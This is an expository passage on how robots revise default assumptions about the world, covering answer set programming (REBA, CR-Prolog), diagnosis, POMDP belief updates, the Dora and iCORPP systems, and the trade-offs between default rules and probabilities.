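Suppose nobody tells the robot anything, and it discovers one step later that the book isn't in the main library. No fact contradicts the default about step 0, so the program still places the book in the main library at the start. Entering the observation as a plain fact would let the book vanish for no reason, as in the murder mystery, and entering it as a constraint would leave no answer set, as with the missing trolley. A person would reason backwards that the book can't have been there at the start, because nothing has moved it.

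Sridharan and colleagues built this backward step into REBA, their office-robot system. The robot keeps a *history*, which lists its observations and its own actions with the step at which each occurred. The history also contains ranked defaults about the starting state. Textbooks are normally in the main library, failing that in the auxiliary library, and failing that in the office, where people take books they have borrowed. The paper works out what the robot should believe about one textbook in four histories, and later adds a fifth:

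| What the robot has observed | Defaults it drops | Where it believes the book is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Main library |
| At the start, not in the main library | First | Auxiliary library |
| At the start, in neither library | First and second | Office |
| One step later, not in the main library | First | Auxiliary library |
| One step later, in none of the three places | All three | Kitchen, the only place left |

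In the fourth history, the robot revises its belief about the past. It concludes that the book was in the auxiliary library from the start and, by inertia, was still there at step 1.

### Dropping a default only when necessary

REBA does this with *consistency-restoring rules*, which a solver may use only if the program has no answer set without them. The rules belong to CR-Prolog, an extension of answer set programming. In simplified form, with `:+` marking such a rule, the textbook program looks like this:

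```
default(1..3).  step(0).
place(main).  place(aux).  place(office).  place(kitchen).
at(main,0)   :- not ab(1).
at(aux,0)    :- not ab(2).
at(office,0) :- not ab(3).
ab(E) :- default(D), default(E), D < E, not ab(D).
1 {at(P,0) : place(P)} 1 :- ab(1), ab(2), ab(3).
at(P,T+1) :- step(T), at(P,T), not -at(P,T+1).
:- at(P,T), absent(P,T).
:- seen(P,T), not at(P,T).
ab(D) :+ default(D).
```

The statement `ab(1)` means that the first default does not apply to this book. The rule for `ab(E)` ranks the defaults by switching off every default below one that applies. If all three fail, the next rule lets the solver choose any place. The two constraints compare predictions with observations, which Sridharan and colleagues call a *reality check*. The constraints reject any answer set that puts the book where the robot has observed that it is absent, or somewhere other than where the robot has seen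 it.

In the fourth history, the robot adds the observation `absent(main,1)`, and the solver proceeds as follows:

1. It first leaves the last rule unused. Nothing supports `ab(1)`, so the book is in the main library at step 0, and by inertia at step 1.
2. The first reality check rejects this, so the program has no answer set.
3. The solver may now use the last rule, but as few times as possible. Using it once, for the first default, gives `ab(1)`.
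4. The second default now applies and puts the book in the auxiliary library at both steps. This contradicts no observation, so the solver stops.

In this encoding, the last rule also handles reports about the starting state, because the defaults contain no consistency check of their own. REBA has a separate copy of each default for every book, so one missing textbook does not affect the robot's presumptions about where the others are.

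In one run that Sridharan and colleagues describe, the robot starts in the office and has to bring a textbook there. It plans to go to the main library, pick up the book, return and put it down. It reaches the library, searches it cell by cell and records that the book isn't there. The solver drops the first default and produces a new plan to go to the auxiliary library, where the robot finds the book. The robot's record of its own movements is still valid, so the new plan starts from the main library.

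If the same program plans and revises defaults, it may drop a default just to make a plan possible. A program also has no answer set if no plan reaches the goal. If the main library were locked, the solver could restore consistency by dropping the first default and assuming that the book is in the auxiliary library, although no observation suggests that it is there. To prevent this, Sridharan and colleagues first compute how many defaults the observations alone force the robot to drop, and then add a constraint meant to stop the planner from dropping more.

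### The robot that fetched the blue cup

People can also give a robot false information. Pagnucco and colleagues took their example from the 2010 rulebook of RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. Someone asks the robot for the red cup on the kitchen table, but the robot sees only a blue cup and a red plate there.

The robot can recognize three objects: the red cup, the blue cup and the red plate. Its program calls the thing the person wants O1, and assumes only that O1 is one of the three. Everything the person said about O1 becomes a default: it is on the table, it is a cup, and it is red. The program ranks these defaults in that order. All three apply at first, so the robot believes that O1 is the red cup. After it has looked at the table, each candidate violates one of them:

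| If O1 is the | On the table | A cup | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blue cup | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red plate | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the blue cup keeps the two highest-ranked defaults, so the robot picks it up. Its goal is to hold O1 throughout, but its belief about which object O1 is changes. Pagnucco and colleagues considered this more accurate than revising the goal, because existing methods change a goal only when someone asks them to.

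The result depends on the ranking. If the person were a child making a red collage, colour should outrank type, and the robot should bring the plate. The paper takes the ranking as given and describes working out the right one as a complex task. The robot also cannot conclude that the person wanted only the red cup. If the person's medicine is in the red cup, hearing that the robot failed would be more useful than getting the blue cup, so the robot should at least report the substitution.

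The paper's main theoretical result connects these defaults with belief revision in the *situation calculus*, a logic in which every situation results from a series of actions. In a version by Shapiro, Pagnucco, Lespérance and Levesque, each starting situation that the robot considers possible has a plausibility rank, with 0 the most plausible. The ranks never change, but each observation eliminates the situations inconsistent with it. The robot believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations that remain.

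Leaving out the plate, the cup example has eight starting situations, since O1 is one of two cups and each cup may or may not be on the table. The two in which O1 is the red cup and is on the table have rank 0, the two in which it is the blue cup and is on the table have rank 1, and the four in which it is not on the table have rank 2. When the robot sees the blue cup on the table and no red one, two situations remain possible. Either O1 is the blue cup, with rank 1, or it is the red cup and is somewhere else, with rank 2. The first has the lower rank, so the robot believes that O1 is the blue cup.

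Pagnucco and colleagues proved that, after any sequence of actions and observations, the robot believes a statement under the plausibility ranking exactly when the statement is in every preferred extension of the default theory. This equivalence is useful because a direct implementation of the ranking has to list the starting situations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of things the person mentions. With 20 recognizable objects and five things mentioned, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to match them up. An answer set solver can use the default theory without this list, although its search can still take exponential time in the worst case.

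The paper only sketches the theorem's proof, for lack of space. The theorem covers statements about the world but not about beliefs, such as "the robot believes that it used to believe the cup was red". Each default expresses one simple statement, so a person can't tell the robot that a single item is "a fork or a spoon". The worked example has three objects and two rooms, and the paper reports no timings and no run on a robot. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues wrote in an earlier version, *How to Plan When Being Deliberately Misled*, that they were turning the method into software modules for ROS, a widely used robotics platform.

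### Looking for an event that nobody saw

In both examples, the robot concludes that its initial beliefs were wrong. But those beliefs may have been right, and something may have happened since. *Diagnosis* is the search for an unobserved event that would explain the surprise.

Balduccini and Gelfond, in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, illustrate it with a program that operates an electric circuit. Closing a switch activates a relay, the relay closes a second switch, and the bulb lights up. Two outside events can interfere. The bulb can break, or a power surge can damage the relay, along with the bulb if the bulb has no surge protection. The program closes the switch and the bulb stays dark. If the bulb is protected, the program looks for an explanation like this:

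1. It checks whether its record of actions and observations fits its rules. The rules predict light, so the program has no answer set, which means that something needs explaining.
2. It adds a choice rule that allows outside events at earlier steps, such as `{occurs(E,T) : outside(E)} :- step(T).`
3. The solver returns one answer set for each explanation. Here there are three: the bulb broke, a surge damaged the relay, or both happened.

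This program finds past actions by other agents or nature that lead to the observed present, much as a planner finds future actions of its own that lead to a goal. Balduccini and Gelfond call this "planning in the past". The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes the same approach and reports that some researchers consider diagnosis reducible to planning.

The program then tests the parts that are faulty according to its chosen explanation. If one of them works, the program records that result and runs the solver again to find another explanation. Balduccini and Gelfond proved that this procedure always ends, either with an explanation whose suspect parts are all faulty or with none. If it finds none, the designers should look for a mistake in the rules.

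Finding a part faulty doesn't prove that the presumed explanation is right. In another of their examples, the bulb has no surge protection. The program assumes that the bulb broke, tests it, finds it faulty and has it replaced, but the new bulb stays dark too. A surge must have damaged both the bulb and the relay. The bulb is faulty under both explanations, so testing it could not distinguish them, but testing the relay before the repair would have.

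The solver can also return too many explanations, because any unrelated accident may be added to a good one. Balduccini and Gelfond exclude events unrelated to the unexpected observation, and this step never removes a useful explanation. A programmer can also limit the search to recent events or to a small number of events. These limits can exclude the true explanation, so the program may have to relax them if it finds no explanation.

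Where the robot should look for the missing textbook depends on which of the two kinds of explanation is right. If the book was never in the main library, the robot should try the auxiliary library next. If someone took it ten minutes ago, it is probably on a desk nearby. A robot that saw the book on the shelf this morning can't drop that observation, so it must explain the empty shelf with an event. A robot that only presumed the book was there can use either explanation, and the programmer must specify which one it should prefer.

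### Explaining a bump

Robots can use the same kind of reasoning to interpret their sensors. In *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation*, Shanahan applied it to the Rug Warrior, a small wheeled robot with three bump switches. The robot presumes that space is empty unless it has reason to think otherwise. If a switch closes while it is driving, the program searches for objects, with locations and shapes, that would have caused the bump given the robot's movements. It rules out objects that would also have caused bumps the robot did not feel, such as an obstacle earlier on its path.

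Infinitely many arrangements of objects meet these conditions. A box in front of the robot would explain the bump, but so would a solid block that fills all of space except a tunnel in the exact shape of the robot's path. Shanahan suggested restricting the permitted shapes and mentioned preferring some explanations over others, such as those that attribute nearby bumps to one object. He also defined a *cautious* explanation, which states only that one of the possible explanations is true. It avoids assuming unnecessary obstacles, but it is of little use for planning a route unless the robot can represent it compactly.

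In *Noise, Non-Determinism and Spatial Uncertainty*, Shanahan (1997) called the number of explanations a serious problem with this first account. He instead described an object's boundary by lines whose ends the robot knows only to within certain limits, so that one description covers many slightly different arrangements. The first account had already led to a map-building algorithm that he proved correct and ran on data from a real robot, though only in preliminary experiments. Shanahan's *Reinventing Shakey* describes a theorem-proving system that controls a real robot by interleaving sensing, planning and acting.

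### False readings

All these methods revise presumptions to fit the observations, so a false observation can make the robot give up a true belief. Balduccini and Gelfond assume that observations are correct. REBA allows for sensor error while the robot searches a room, but once the estimated probability of a result is high enough, for example above 0.9, REBA records the result as certain. Sridharan and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of several records is wrong as 1 minus the product of their probabilities. For ten independent records with a probability of 0.95 each, this chance is about 0.4.

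Suppose the robot overlooks the textbook in the main library at step 1 and sees it there at step 5. In the program above, extended to five steps, no starting place fits both observations. If the book started in the main library, the first observation is wrong, and if it started anywhere else, the second is wrong. Dropping defaults doesn't help, so the program has no answer set. REBA's control loop reports failure if it finds no plan, so the robot could stop searching even though it can see the book. The red-cup robot has the same problem because its rules include no way for a cup to get onto the table. If its camera misses the red cup at first and then detects it, the two readings contradict the rules, and every statement follows from the contradiction.

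A programmer can let the solver doubt the robot's eyes as well. This version replaces the first reality check and adds another consistency-restoring rule:

```
:- at(P,T), absent(P,T), not misread(P,T).
misread(P,T) :+ absent(P,T).
```

After the sighting at step 5, the solver now assumes that the robot misread the shelf at step 1, and it keeps the first default. Before the sighting, though, the solver has two equally short explanations of the empty shelf, that the book was never there or that the robot missed it. The robot needs a preference between them. It should probably trust a thorough search, but it should look again after a glance through the door.

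Some false readings can be filtered out before they reach the logic. Shanahan's 1997 paper concerns the Khepera robot, whose infrared sensors return a fluctuating number from 0 to 1023. With a single threshold, a value close to it would produce repeated reports of an obstacle appearing and disappearing. His program reports an obstacle when the value rises above one threshold, and free space only when it falls below a second, lower one. The theory represents the remaining noise as an unknown quantity within fixed limits, so an explanation can attribute part of a reading to noise.

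### Several equally good explanations

If several explanations fit, a robot can act on one of them or look for a plan that works under all of them. Sridharan and colleagues' planner takes the first approach and accepts any plan that reaches the goal from at least one of the possible current states. As with competing extensions, this is reasonable when a mistake does little harm, as in a search. In the fifth history, if the building had a common room as well as a kitchen, the robot would go to one and then, if necessary, the other. The same approach would be a poor policy for the circuit, where acting on the wrong explanation means replacing parts that still work.

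The explanation that drops the fewest defaults isn't always the most likely one. Suppose the robot can explain what it sees by dropping either one default that fails once in a thousand cases or two that each fail once in ten. If the defaults fail independently, the second explanation is about twelve times as likely as the first, but a solver that minimizes the number of dropped defaults will choose the first. A programmer can correct this by weighting the defaults differently, which requires some idea of how often each one fails.

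### Actions that the robot can't undo

Withdrawing a presumption doesn't undo the actions the robot based on it. In the red-cup example, the robot can pick up an object only if its gripper is empty, and the rules include no action for putting an object down. If the red cup turns up after the robot has taken the blue one, the robot can correct its belief but can't fetch the right cup. Adding a put-down action would solve this, but some actions, such as shredding a document or mixing two chemicals, can't be undone.

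Mistakes do little harm in the published examples. After a mistake, REBA's robot has to walk to another room, and it can always put down what it has picked up. In the circuit example, a mistake uses up a spare bulb. These examples therefore provide no evidence about tasks in which a single wrong step causes lasting damage.

Before such a step the robot should check its presumption, and in an answer set program one constraint can require this. If a robot clears the reading room and throws away boxes that it presumes to be empty, the programmer can add:

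```
:- do(discard(X),T), not seen_empty(X,T).
```

The robot can still go to a box on the presumption that it is empty, but it can't discard the box until it has looked inside. The programmer has to know which actions need such a constraint, and the check is only as reliable as the camera.

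## Combining default rules with probabilistic planning

A robot that has looked for a textbook in the main library without finding it must decide whether to look again or record that the book isn't there. Default rules don't settle this, because the answer depends on how often the camera misses a book and how long another look takes. Probabilistic models handle such questions well, but a model that covers everything in a building soon becomes too large to solve. Several groups have therefore built robots that reason with general knowledge about the whole building and calculate with probabilities only for the task at hand.

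### Planning with a belief state

The usual probabilistic model for such tasks is the POMDP. It consists of

- the possible states, actions and observations;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the robot observes o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward for each action in each state, which is negative if the action costs something.

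The robot can't see the state directly, so it keeps a *belief state*, a probability b(s) for every state s. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

For each possible state s′, the robot uses its old belief to calculate the probability of being in s′ after the action. It multiplies this by the probability of the observation in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

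Suppose the textbook is in the library with probability 0.7 and somewhere else with probability 0.3. A search misses a book that is there 20 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't. Searching doesn't move the book, so the sum is just the old belief. If the first search finds nothing, the two products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the library and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for elsewhere. Dividing each by their total, 0.44, gives 0.32 and 0.68. Further failed searches continue the pattern:

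| Failed searches | In the library | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

A robot that treats a conclusion as settled once its probability reaches 0.9 would therefore search twice. The calculation assumes the misses are independent. If the book is hidden behind a larger one, a second look from the same spot will probably miss it too, and the robot will become too sure that the book is elsewhere.

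Solving a POMDP produces a *policy*, which gives an action for every belief state, chosen to maximize the average total reward. A policy doesn't need a fixed threshold. After one failed search, a second has about a one in four chance of finding the book (0.32 × 0.8). If finding it would save a twenty-minute round trip to the auxiliary library, the second search saves about five minutes on average. It is therefore worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. A robot with a threshold of 0.9 would search again in both cases.

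Probabilistic planning is difficult because of the number of states. Suppose a building has four rooms, and the robot's map divides each into four cells. With one book, there are 16 × 16 states in which the robot isn't holding it and 16 in which it is, 272 in all. A second book raises the total to 4,608. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the best solvers in 2018 could handle a few hundred states if both the robot's actions and its sensors were unreliable.

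### Rules for rooms and probabilities for cells

REBA, the office-robot system of Sridharan and colleagues, keeps each POMDP small by building a new one for each step of a plan. An answer set program plans in terms of rooms, using ranked defaults about where things are. For a textbook in the main library, the system works like this:

1. The answer set program produces a plan of *abstract actions*: go to the main library, pick up the book, return to the office, put the book down.
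2. For each abstract action, the system selects the part of the domain that matters. It keeps the objects that the action mentions, those whose properties it changes and those that its preconditions involve. For picking up the book, these are the robot, the book and the main library.
3. It builds a POMDP in terms of cells. If the library has four cells, there are 21 states: 16 in which the robot and the book are each in some cell, four in which the robot holds the book, and one that marks the end.
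4. A solver computes an approximate policy. The robot moves, looks, and updates its belief until the policy chooses to stop.
5. The system translates the result into a statement about rooms, such as "the robot holds the book", and adds it to the robot's history as a fact.
6. If the result differs from what the plan predicted, the answer set program explains the difference and plans again.

The system takes its probabilities from trials. If the robot tries ten times to move to a neighbouring cell, arrives eight times, stays put once and overshoots once, the system uses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In one worked example, the robot earns 100 points for stopping with the book in its gripper, loses 100 for stopping without it, and loses 1 for every other action. The system can often reuse a solved POMDP, since finding a different book in the same room changes only some of the numbers.

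The default that textbooks are in the main library determines which room the robot searches, but it has no probability attached. The POMDP then starts with every cell in that room equally likely. In the POMDP that Sridharan and colleagues construct for picking up a book, every state places the book somewhere in the room, so none represents the possibility that it is elsewhere. With four cells and a camera that is right 95 percent of the time, a robot that has looked in three cells without finding the book would give the fourth a probability of 0.86, even if the book were in another building. After looking there too without success, it would again consider all four equally likely. The system treats such a failure to settle on any cell as a failed action, and the robot records that the book isn't in the library without calculating how probable that is. Adding a state for "elsewhere", as in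 the library example above, would let the robot calculate that probability.

Colaco and Sridharan (2015), in *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics*, left out the POMDP because computing a policy for every abstract action is slow. Their robot waiter plans in smaller steps with its answer set program and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs while it carries out each step. In one example, it has to return a dish to the kitchen, but somebody has locked the door. When the door doesn't open, the program infers that someone locked it, and the robot asks for help and replans. This approach needs less computation, but a belief update alone doesn't determine where the robot should look next, so the logical plan has to specify that.

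### The cost of treating a probable result as certain

Each time such a robot records a probable result as a fact, it discards the remaining doubt, and the chance of at least one wrong record grows. For ten independent results with a probability of 0.9 each, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, by the formula given earlier. This is the worst case for a threshold of 0.9, because recorded results usually exceed the threshold, as the 0.915 in the library example does. If one result depends on an earlier one, the formula must use its probability given that the earlier one is right.

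Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the figure for ten results to about 10 percent, but then the robot has to search the library four times instead of twice. A programmer could also use a high threshold only for results that lead to actions the robot can't undo.

Colaco and Sridharan argue that a wrong record matters less in a nonmonotonic system, because the program can recover when later observations contradict it. The misread shelf example showed that this works only if the rules allow the solver to treat an observation as mistaken. Recording a fact also loses information that could be useful before any contradiction appears. Suppose the textbook is in the main library with probability 0.7, in the auxiliary library with probability 0.2 and somewhere else with probability 0.1. The robot searches the main library twice, then the auxiliary library twice, and finds nothing. If it has kept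 the probabilities, its belief that the book is in the main library falls to 0.085 after the first two searches but rises to 0.21 after the other two, so a third search there might be worthwhile. A robot that has recorded that the book isn't in the main library has no reason to go back.

### Assumptions with probabilities

Dora, the robot built by Hanheide and colleagues, had to find a copy of *AI Magazine* in an unfamiliar office area, starting without a map. Its general knowledge consists of probabilities instead of default rules. For example, a meeting room contains a magazine with probability 0.8. Dora still plans with presumptions, each with a probability.

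The planner makes a presumption with an *assumptive action*, a step that changes nothing in the world but adds an assumption that later steps can use. All assumptive actions come before the physical ones, and their assumptions can't contradict each other or anything the robot knows. Dora's initial plan assumed that an unexplored spot on the map led to a meeting room (probability 0.304) and that the room contained a magazine (0.8). The physical steps were to go there, choose camera positions and search. The plan's probability was the product of those two probabilities, about 0.24.

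To choose between plans, the planner adds up the costs of the steps and a penalty for unlikely assumptions:

score = total cost of the steps + (1 − probability of the assumptions) × R

R is the reward for reaching the goal, and the robot chooses the plan with the lowest score. In the earlier example, the choice is between the library, ten minutes away, where the textbook is with probability 0.7, and Professor Lee's office, two minutes away. If R is 10, the scores are 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 for the library and 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 for the office. These equal the average search times calculated earlier, because a wrong guess adds one ten-minute walk. If R is 100, the scores are 40 and 72, so the robot goes to the library first, although starting with the office is faster on average. The formula treats a wrong assumption as losing the whole reward, but the robot can replan and usually loses only some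 time. Hanheide and colleagues accept that such plans are not optimal in an uncertain world.

A classical planner, which treats every action as reliable, produces most of the plan. When the robot reaches a step whose result depends on an uncertain assumption, such as searching the meeting room, the system switches to a POMDP planner. The POMDP starts with only that assumption, here that the magazine is in the room, with probability 0.8. The system then adds the facts that are most informative about the assumption, in this case which of four groups of camera views would show the magazine. Unlike REBA's POMDP for picking up a book, this one includes the possibility that the object isn't in the room, so each unsuccessful look lowers the probability that it is. Once the belief passes a threshold, the system records the magazine as present or absent and returns to the classical planner.

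### Explaining why a search failed

If no plan has a high enough chance of success to be worth carrying out, Dora reports failure and looks for an explanation, which is a set of assumptions under which its past actions would have produced what it saw. The planner finds one by replaying those actions from different starting assumptions. An explanation has to state where the magazine is or that it doesn't exist, so dropping the assumption that it was in the meeting room isn't enough.

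For this purpose only, the planner uses a larger set of rules. They include ways actions can fail, such as a blocked route, and let Dora assume new general knowledge, for example that meeting rooms contain containers and that magazines can be inside them. The extra rules would slow the search too much during normal planning.

Dora ranks explanations by the product of their assumptions' probabilities. In one run, the most likely explanation was that the magazine didn't exist, with a probability of 0.82. In another, a person had told Dora that it was in a meeting room, where a magazine would be expected, and the most likely explanation was that the magazine was in a container there, with a product of 0.65. Dora can then look for a person and ask whether the room has a container and whether a magazine is in it. If both answers are yes, it updates its knowledge.

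The ranking is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. The assumption that meeting rooms have containers was assigned a probability of 1, and Hanheide and colleagues call it an open question how to assign probabilities to general knowledge the robot has just invented.

### How Dora performed

Hanheide and colleagues tested the robot Dora in an area with two offices, a meeting room and a corridor. Nobody was allowed to intervene, and a run counted as failed if Dora stood still for more than five minutes.

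| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Explore the area and build a map | 7 of 7 |
| Determine the type of every room | 6 of 6 |
| Find a magazine, starting without a map | 11 of 21 |
| Explain why it couldn't find a hidden magazine | 6 of 7 |
| Check an explanation by asking a person | 1 of 2 |

They report 31 successes in 46 runs, but the runs in the table add up to 43. The total apparently counts three failed searches twice, because those searches also served as tests of the explanations.

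Five of the ten failed searches ended because replanning took too long, three because of perception errors and two because the battery ran out. The timeouts occurred when Dora was very uncertain about the room types, so every plan looked unlikely and the planner took a long time to find one. Using a POMDP for the searches kept the probabilistic part small, but choosing between assumptions was itself a hard problem.

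Dora found the magazine in 7 of 14 runs when it was in the meeting room and in 4 of 7 when it was in an office, where Dora's knowledge gave it a probability below 0.05. The misleading presumption did not visibly reduce the success rate, though 21 runs are too few to show a small effect. Successful searches took 22 minutes on average. The experimenters had set the probability of 0.8 for magazines in meeting rooms by hand because their vision software could recognize only flat objects. The trials therefore don't test whether Dora's usual sources of general knowledge are accurate.

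The count of six explanations in seven runs includes inaccurate ones. The magazine was always on a shelf in the meeting room, out of the robot's sight. Dora rated the explanation closest to the truth, that the magazine was in a container in that room, as the most likely in only two runs. In the other four runs with an explanation, it concluded that the way was blocked or that there was no magazine. In the seventh run, the planner ran out of memory. Dora also can't explain a failure it doesn't notice. In one failed search, it mistook something else for the magazine and considered the task complete.

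Dora was better at deciding when to ask for help. When it had only its laser scanner to determine the room types, it asked people and took ten minutes on average. When it also had a camera, it was unsure only about the meeting room, asked only about that, and finished in three and a half minutes.

### Using rules to build the probabilistic model

In REBA, an answer set program chooses the steps and a POMDP carries them out. *iCORPP* (Zhang and Stone, 2020) uses rules to build the POMDP, which then chooses all the actions. The rules are in P-log, an extension of answer set programming. A P-log program can state that a value is random and give its probabilities, for example that a morning request is for coffee with probability 0.8. Each answer set then has a probability too.

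They distinguish between what the robot wants to change or find out, such as its position or a customer's order, and what it only needs to adapt to, such as the time or the weather. Only the former becomes part of the POMDP. The method works as follows:

1. The robot collects the facts it can, and default rules fill the gaps.
2. The program computes every combination of values that is consistent with the facts and rules. These combinations become the states.
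3. If the robot can't observe the state directly, the probabilities of the combinations become its initial belief.
4. Further rules supply the probabilities of each action's results.
5. A solver computes a policy, which the robot follows. If the facts change so that the states no longer fit, the robot goes back to the first step.

Morning sunlight can blind a robot's laser scanner as it drives through a building. By default, the robot assumes that an area near a window is sunny in the morning. Its model assigns a 0.9 probability of getting lost in a sunny area, so the solver avoids it. If the robot observes that there is no sun, it drops the assumption and builds a new model in which the short route through the area is safe. With 30 positions, five kinds of weather and three times of day, a single model that also tracked people and sunlight would need more than 2⁶⁹ states, according to Zhang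 and Stone, while theirs needs 60.

They also tested the method on a robot that takes orders by voice and must work out what to deliver, to which room and for whom. It can ask questions, but it often mishears the answers. Only professors who have paid and students who have registered may order. If the records don't mention a payment or registration, the robot assumes by default that there was none. In simulations, they compared several versions:

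| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules and probabilities, but no questions | 19 percent of orders correct |
| Fixed list of yes-or-no questions | About 90 percent correct, at an average cost of about 44 |
| POMDP alone | More than 90 percent correct, at a cost of 14.3 |
| POMDP with logical rules | As accurate as the POMDP alone, at a cost of 10.5 |

An open question carried a penalty of 1 and a yes-or-no question a penalty of 2. The rules helped by reducing the number of possible orders from 40 to 24. Adding probabilities about what people usually want at a given time improved the results further. When the experimenters gave the robot the wrong time of day, it made more mistakes if the penalty for a wrong delivery was small. If the penalty was large, it asked more questions and recovered.

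However, if a default wrongly removes a state, the robot may be unable to recover it. Suppose Carol has paid but the records don't show it. The robot presumes that she hasn't, so no state of the POMDP has Carol as the customer. The belief update multiplies old beliefs, so a missing state can't gain any probability, however clearly Carol states her name. In REBA, a wrong default about a room leads to a failed search, and the answer set program then withdraws the default. In iCORPP, the robot reconsiders its defaults only when its collected facts change, and the conversation with Carol adds no facts. A safer design would give unlikely customers a small probability instead of removing them.

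In a simulated building, Zhang and Stone compared the method with a robot whose policies never changed. When a slow-moving person blocked the usual route, the method cut the average trip between two of the locations from 252 to 116 seconds, and between another two from 193 to 151. The other four trips took about the same time with either approach, because the person wasn't in the way. Building the models took 28 percent of the total time, and solving them took less than 1 percent. A physical robot also took the longer route to avoid the sunlight, but the experimenters had told it the time and the weather.

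Uncertain information can also come from sources other than a POMDP. The Edinburgh group's household agents of 2025 and 2026, for example, use a language model's predictions and a short record of the user's behaviour. A camera's error rate is easy to measure by repeated trials, but nobody can apply the formula for wrong records to such predictions until someone has measured how often they are right. Until then, it is safer to ask the user in doubtful cases, as the 2026 agent does.

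### One language for rules and probabilities

REBA, Dora and iCORPP all pass results between separate reasoners. The alternative is to express both rules and probabilities in a single language, so that the robot never has to turn a probability into a fact. P-log is one such language. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) describes another, PC+, which extends an action language that already includes inertia and indirect effects.

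PC+ lets a programmer state probabilities where they are known and list the possibilities without numbers where they are not. In Eiter and Lukasiewicz's example, object 1 is at place b with probability 0.8 and object 2 with probability 0.6. A robot that tries to pick something up at b gets one of the objects there, but the probability of getting a particular one is unknown. Both objects are at b with probability 0.48, and only object 1 is there with probability 0.32. The robot therefore ends up with object 1 with a probability between 0.32 and 0.80, depending on which one it takes when both are there. A POMDP would require a single probability, which the programmer would have to make up if it were unknown.

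This is close to the spirit of default reasoning, since McCarthy and Hayes objected to probabilities mainly because the numbers are often unavailable. It also makes planning harder, because a plan may then have a range of success rates instead of one. PC+ can't fully model the searching robot in the library example, though. It assumes that observations are always correct, so it can't represent a camera that misses books, and it has no costs or rewards, so it can't weigh another search against a long walk.

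P-log also lacks rewards. Zhang and Stone note that none of the languages they reviewed for combining logic and probability supports planning to maximize long-term reward when the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. They built their model in P-log but specified the rewards outside it and used a separate solver for planning. Sridharan and colleagues add that languages that unify logical and probabilistic reasoning require a lot of computation, and that robot builders often give up some expressiveness or guarantees of correctness for speed.

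## When to use default rules and when to use probabilities

The default rule "textbooks are normally in the library" contains no information about how often it fails or how serious a failure would be. Robots that combine rules with probabilities still need those figures for some decisions, so a designer has to work out which knowledge can safely be left as rules.

### What a default rule leaves out

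As with the library and Professor Lee's office, it can be faster to search the less likely place first. Suppose an object is in room A with probability 0.7 and in room B with probability 0.3, and searching A takes ten minutes while searching B takes two. A robot that presumes the object is in A, its normal place, starts there and needs 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6 minutes on average. Starting with B takes 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 minutes on average. The robot should start with the room that has the higher probability of finding the object per minute of searching, which is 0.07 for A and 0.15 for B. Room A should come first only if the object is there more than five times in six. The rule "normally in A" is equally true at 0.7 and 0.9, but the robot should start with B at 0.7 and with A at 0.9.

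Following a default rule can be a poor choice when mistakes are serious, even if the rule is almost always right. Suppose a corridor floor is dry 99 times in 100, and the robot falls if it is wet. A fall costs 1,000 and a detour costs 5, in the same units. Crossing the corridor costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on average, so the robot should take the detour. A robot that presumes the floor is dry will cross every time, at twice the cost of the detour on average.

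In general, a robot should act on a default only if the chance that it is wrong is smaller than the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the mistake. Here the precaution costs 5 and a fall costs 1,000, so the limit is 0.005. If a fall cost only 100, the limit would be 0.05 and the robot could rely on the default. How reliable a default must be therefore depends on these costs.

The robot could also check the floor first. If a look has a cost of 1 and always reveals a wet floor, looking and detouring only if the floor is wet has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.05, far less than either alternative. But a planner that assumes the floor is dry won't include a look in its plan unless a programmer adds a constraint like the one for boxes that the robot presumes to be empty.

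A programmer can also build the costs into the rule, for example by having the robot presume that floors are wet until it sees otherwise. This works as long as the costs stay the same. If building work lengthens the detour and raises its cost to 20, the robot should cross, but it will still take the detour if it follows the rule.

### Attaching a number to each rule

One option is to give every default a number that expresses how confident the program is in it. In *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* (1983), Rich argued that default reasoning is reasoning about what is likely, so a program should keep the degrees of confidence that default logic discards. She borrowed *certainty factors* from Mycin, a medical expert system. They run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), and 0 means that the evidence is balanced or missing.

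Her program multiplies the factors along a chain of reasoning. If birds fly with a factor of 0.9, and the program is 0.9 certain that Tweety is a bird, it concludes with a factor of 0.81 that Tweety flies. Confidence therefore drops as the chain gets longer, which doesn't happen with ordinary default conclusions.

The numbers also help resolve conflicts between default rules. Suppose Republicans are typically not pacifists (0.8), Quakers typically are (0.99), and Bill is both. Default logic gives two extensions, one in which Bill is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Rich's program accepts the better-supported conclusion and subtracts the evidence against it, so Bill is a pacifist with a factor of 0.19. The answer doesn't depend on the order in which the program applies the rules, and nobody has to find the conflicting rules and write exceptions for them.

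If one rule covers a special case of the other, as with ostriches and birds, the program keeps the more specific rule's factor without subtracting anything. This works only if that rule has the higher factor. For the fire door, the designer would have to give "fire doors are closed" a higher factor than "doors are open", which is much the same as ranking the rules.

Rich acknowledged that adjusting the numbers can change the outcome. If the factor for Quakers were 0.79 instead of 0.99, the program would conclude that Bill is not a pacifist. The original result of 0.19 also isn't a probability, so a robot can't use it to calculate the expected loss from a mistake.

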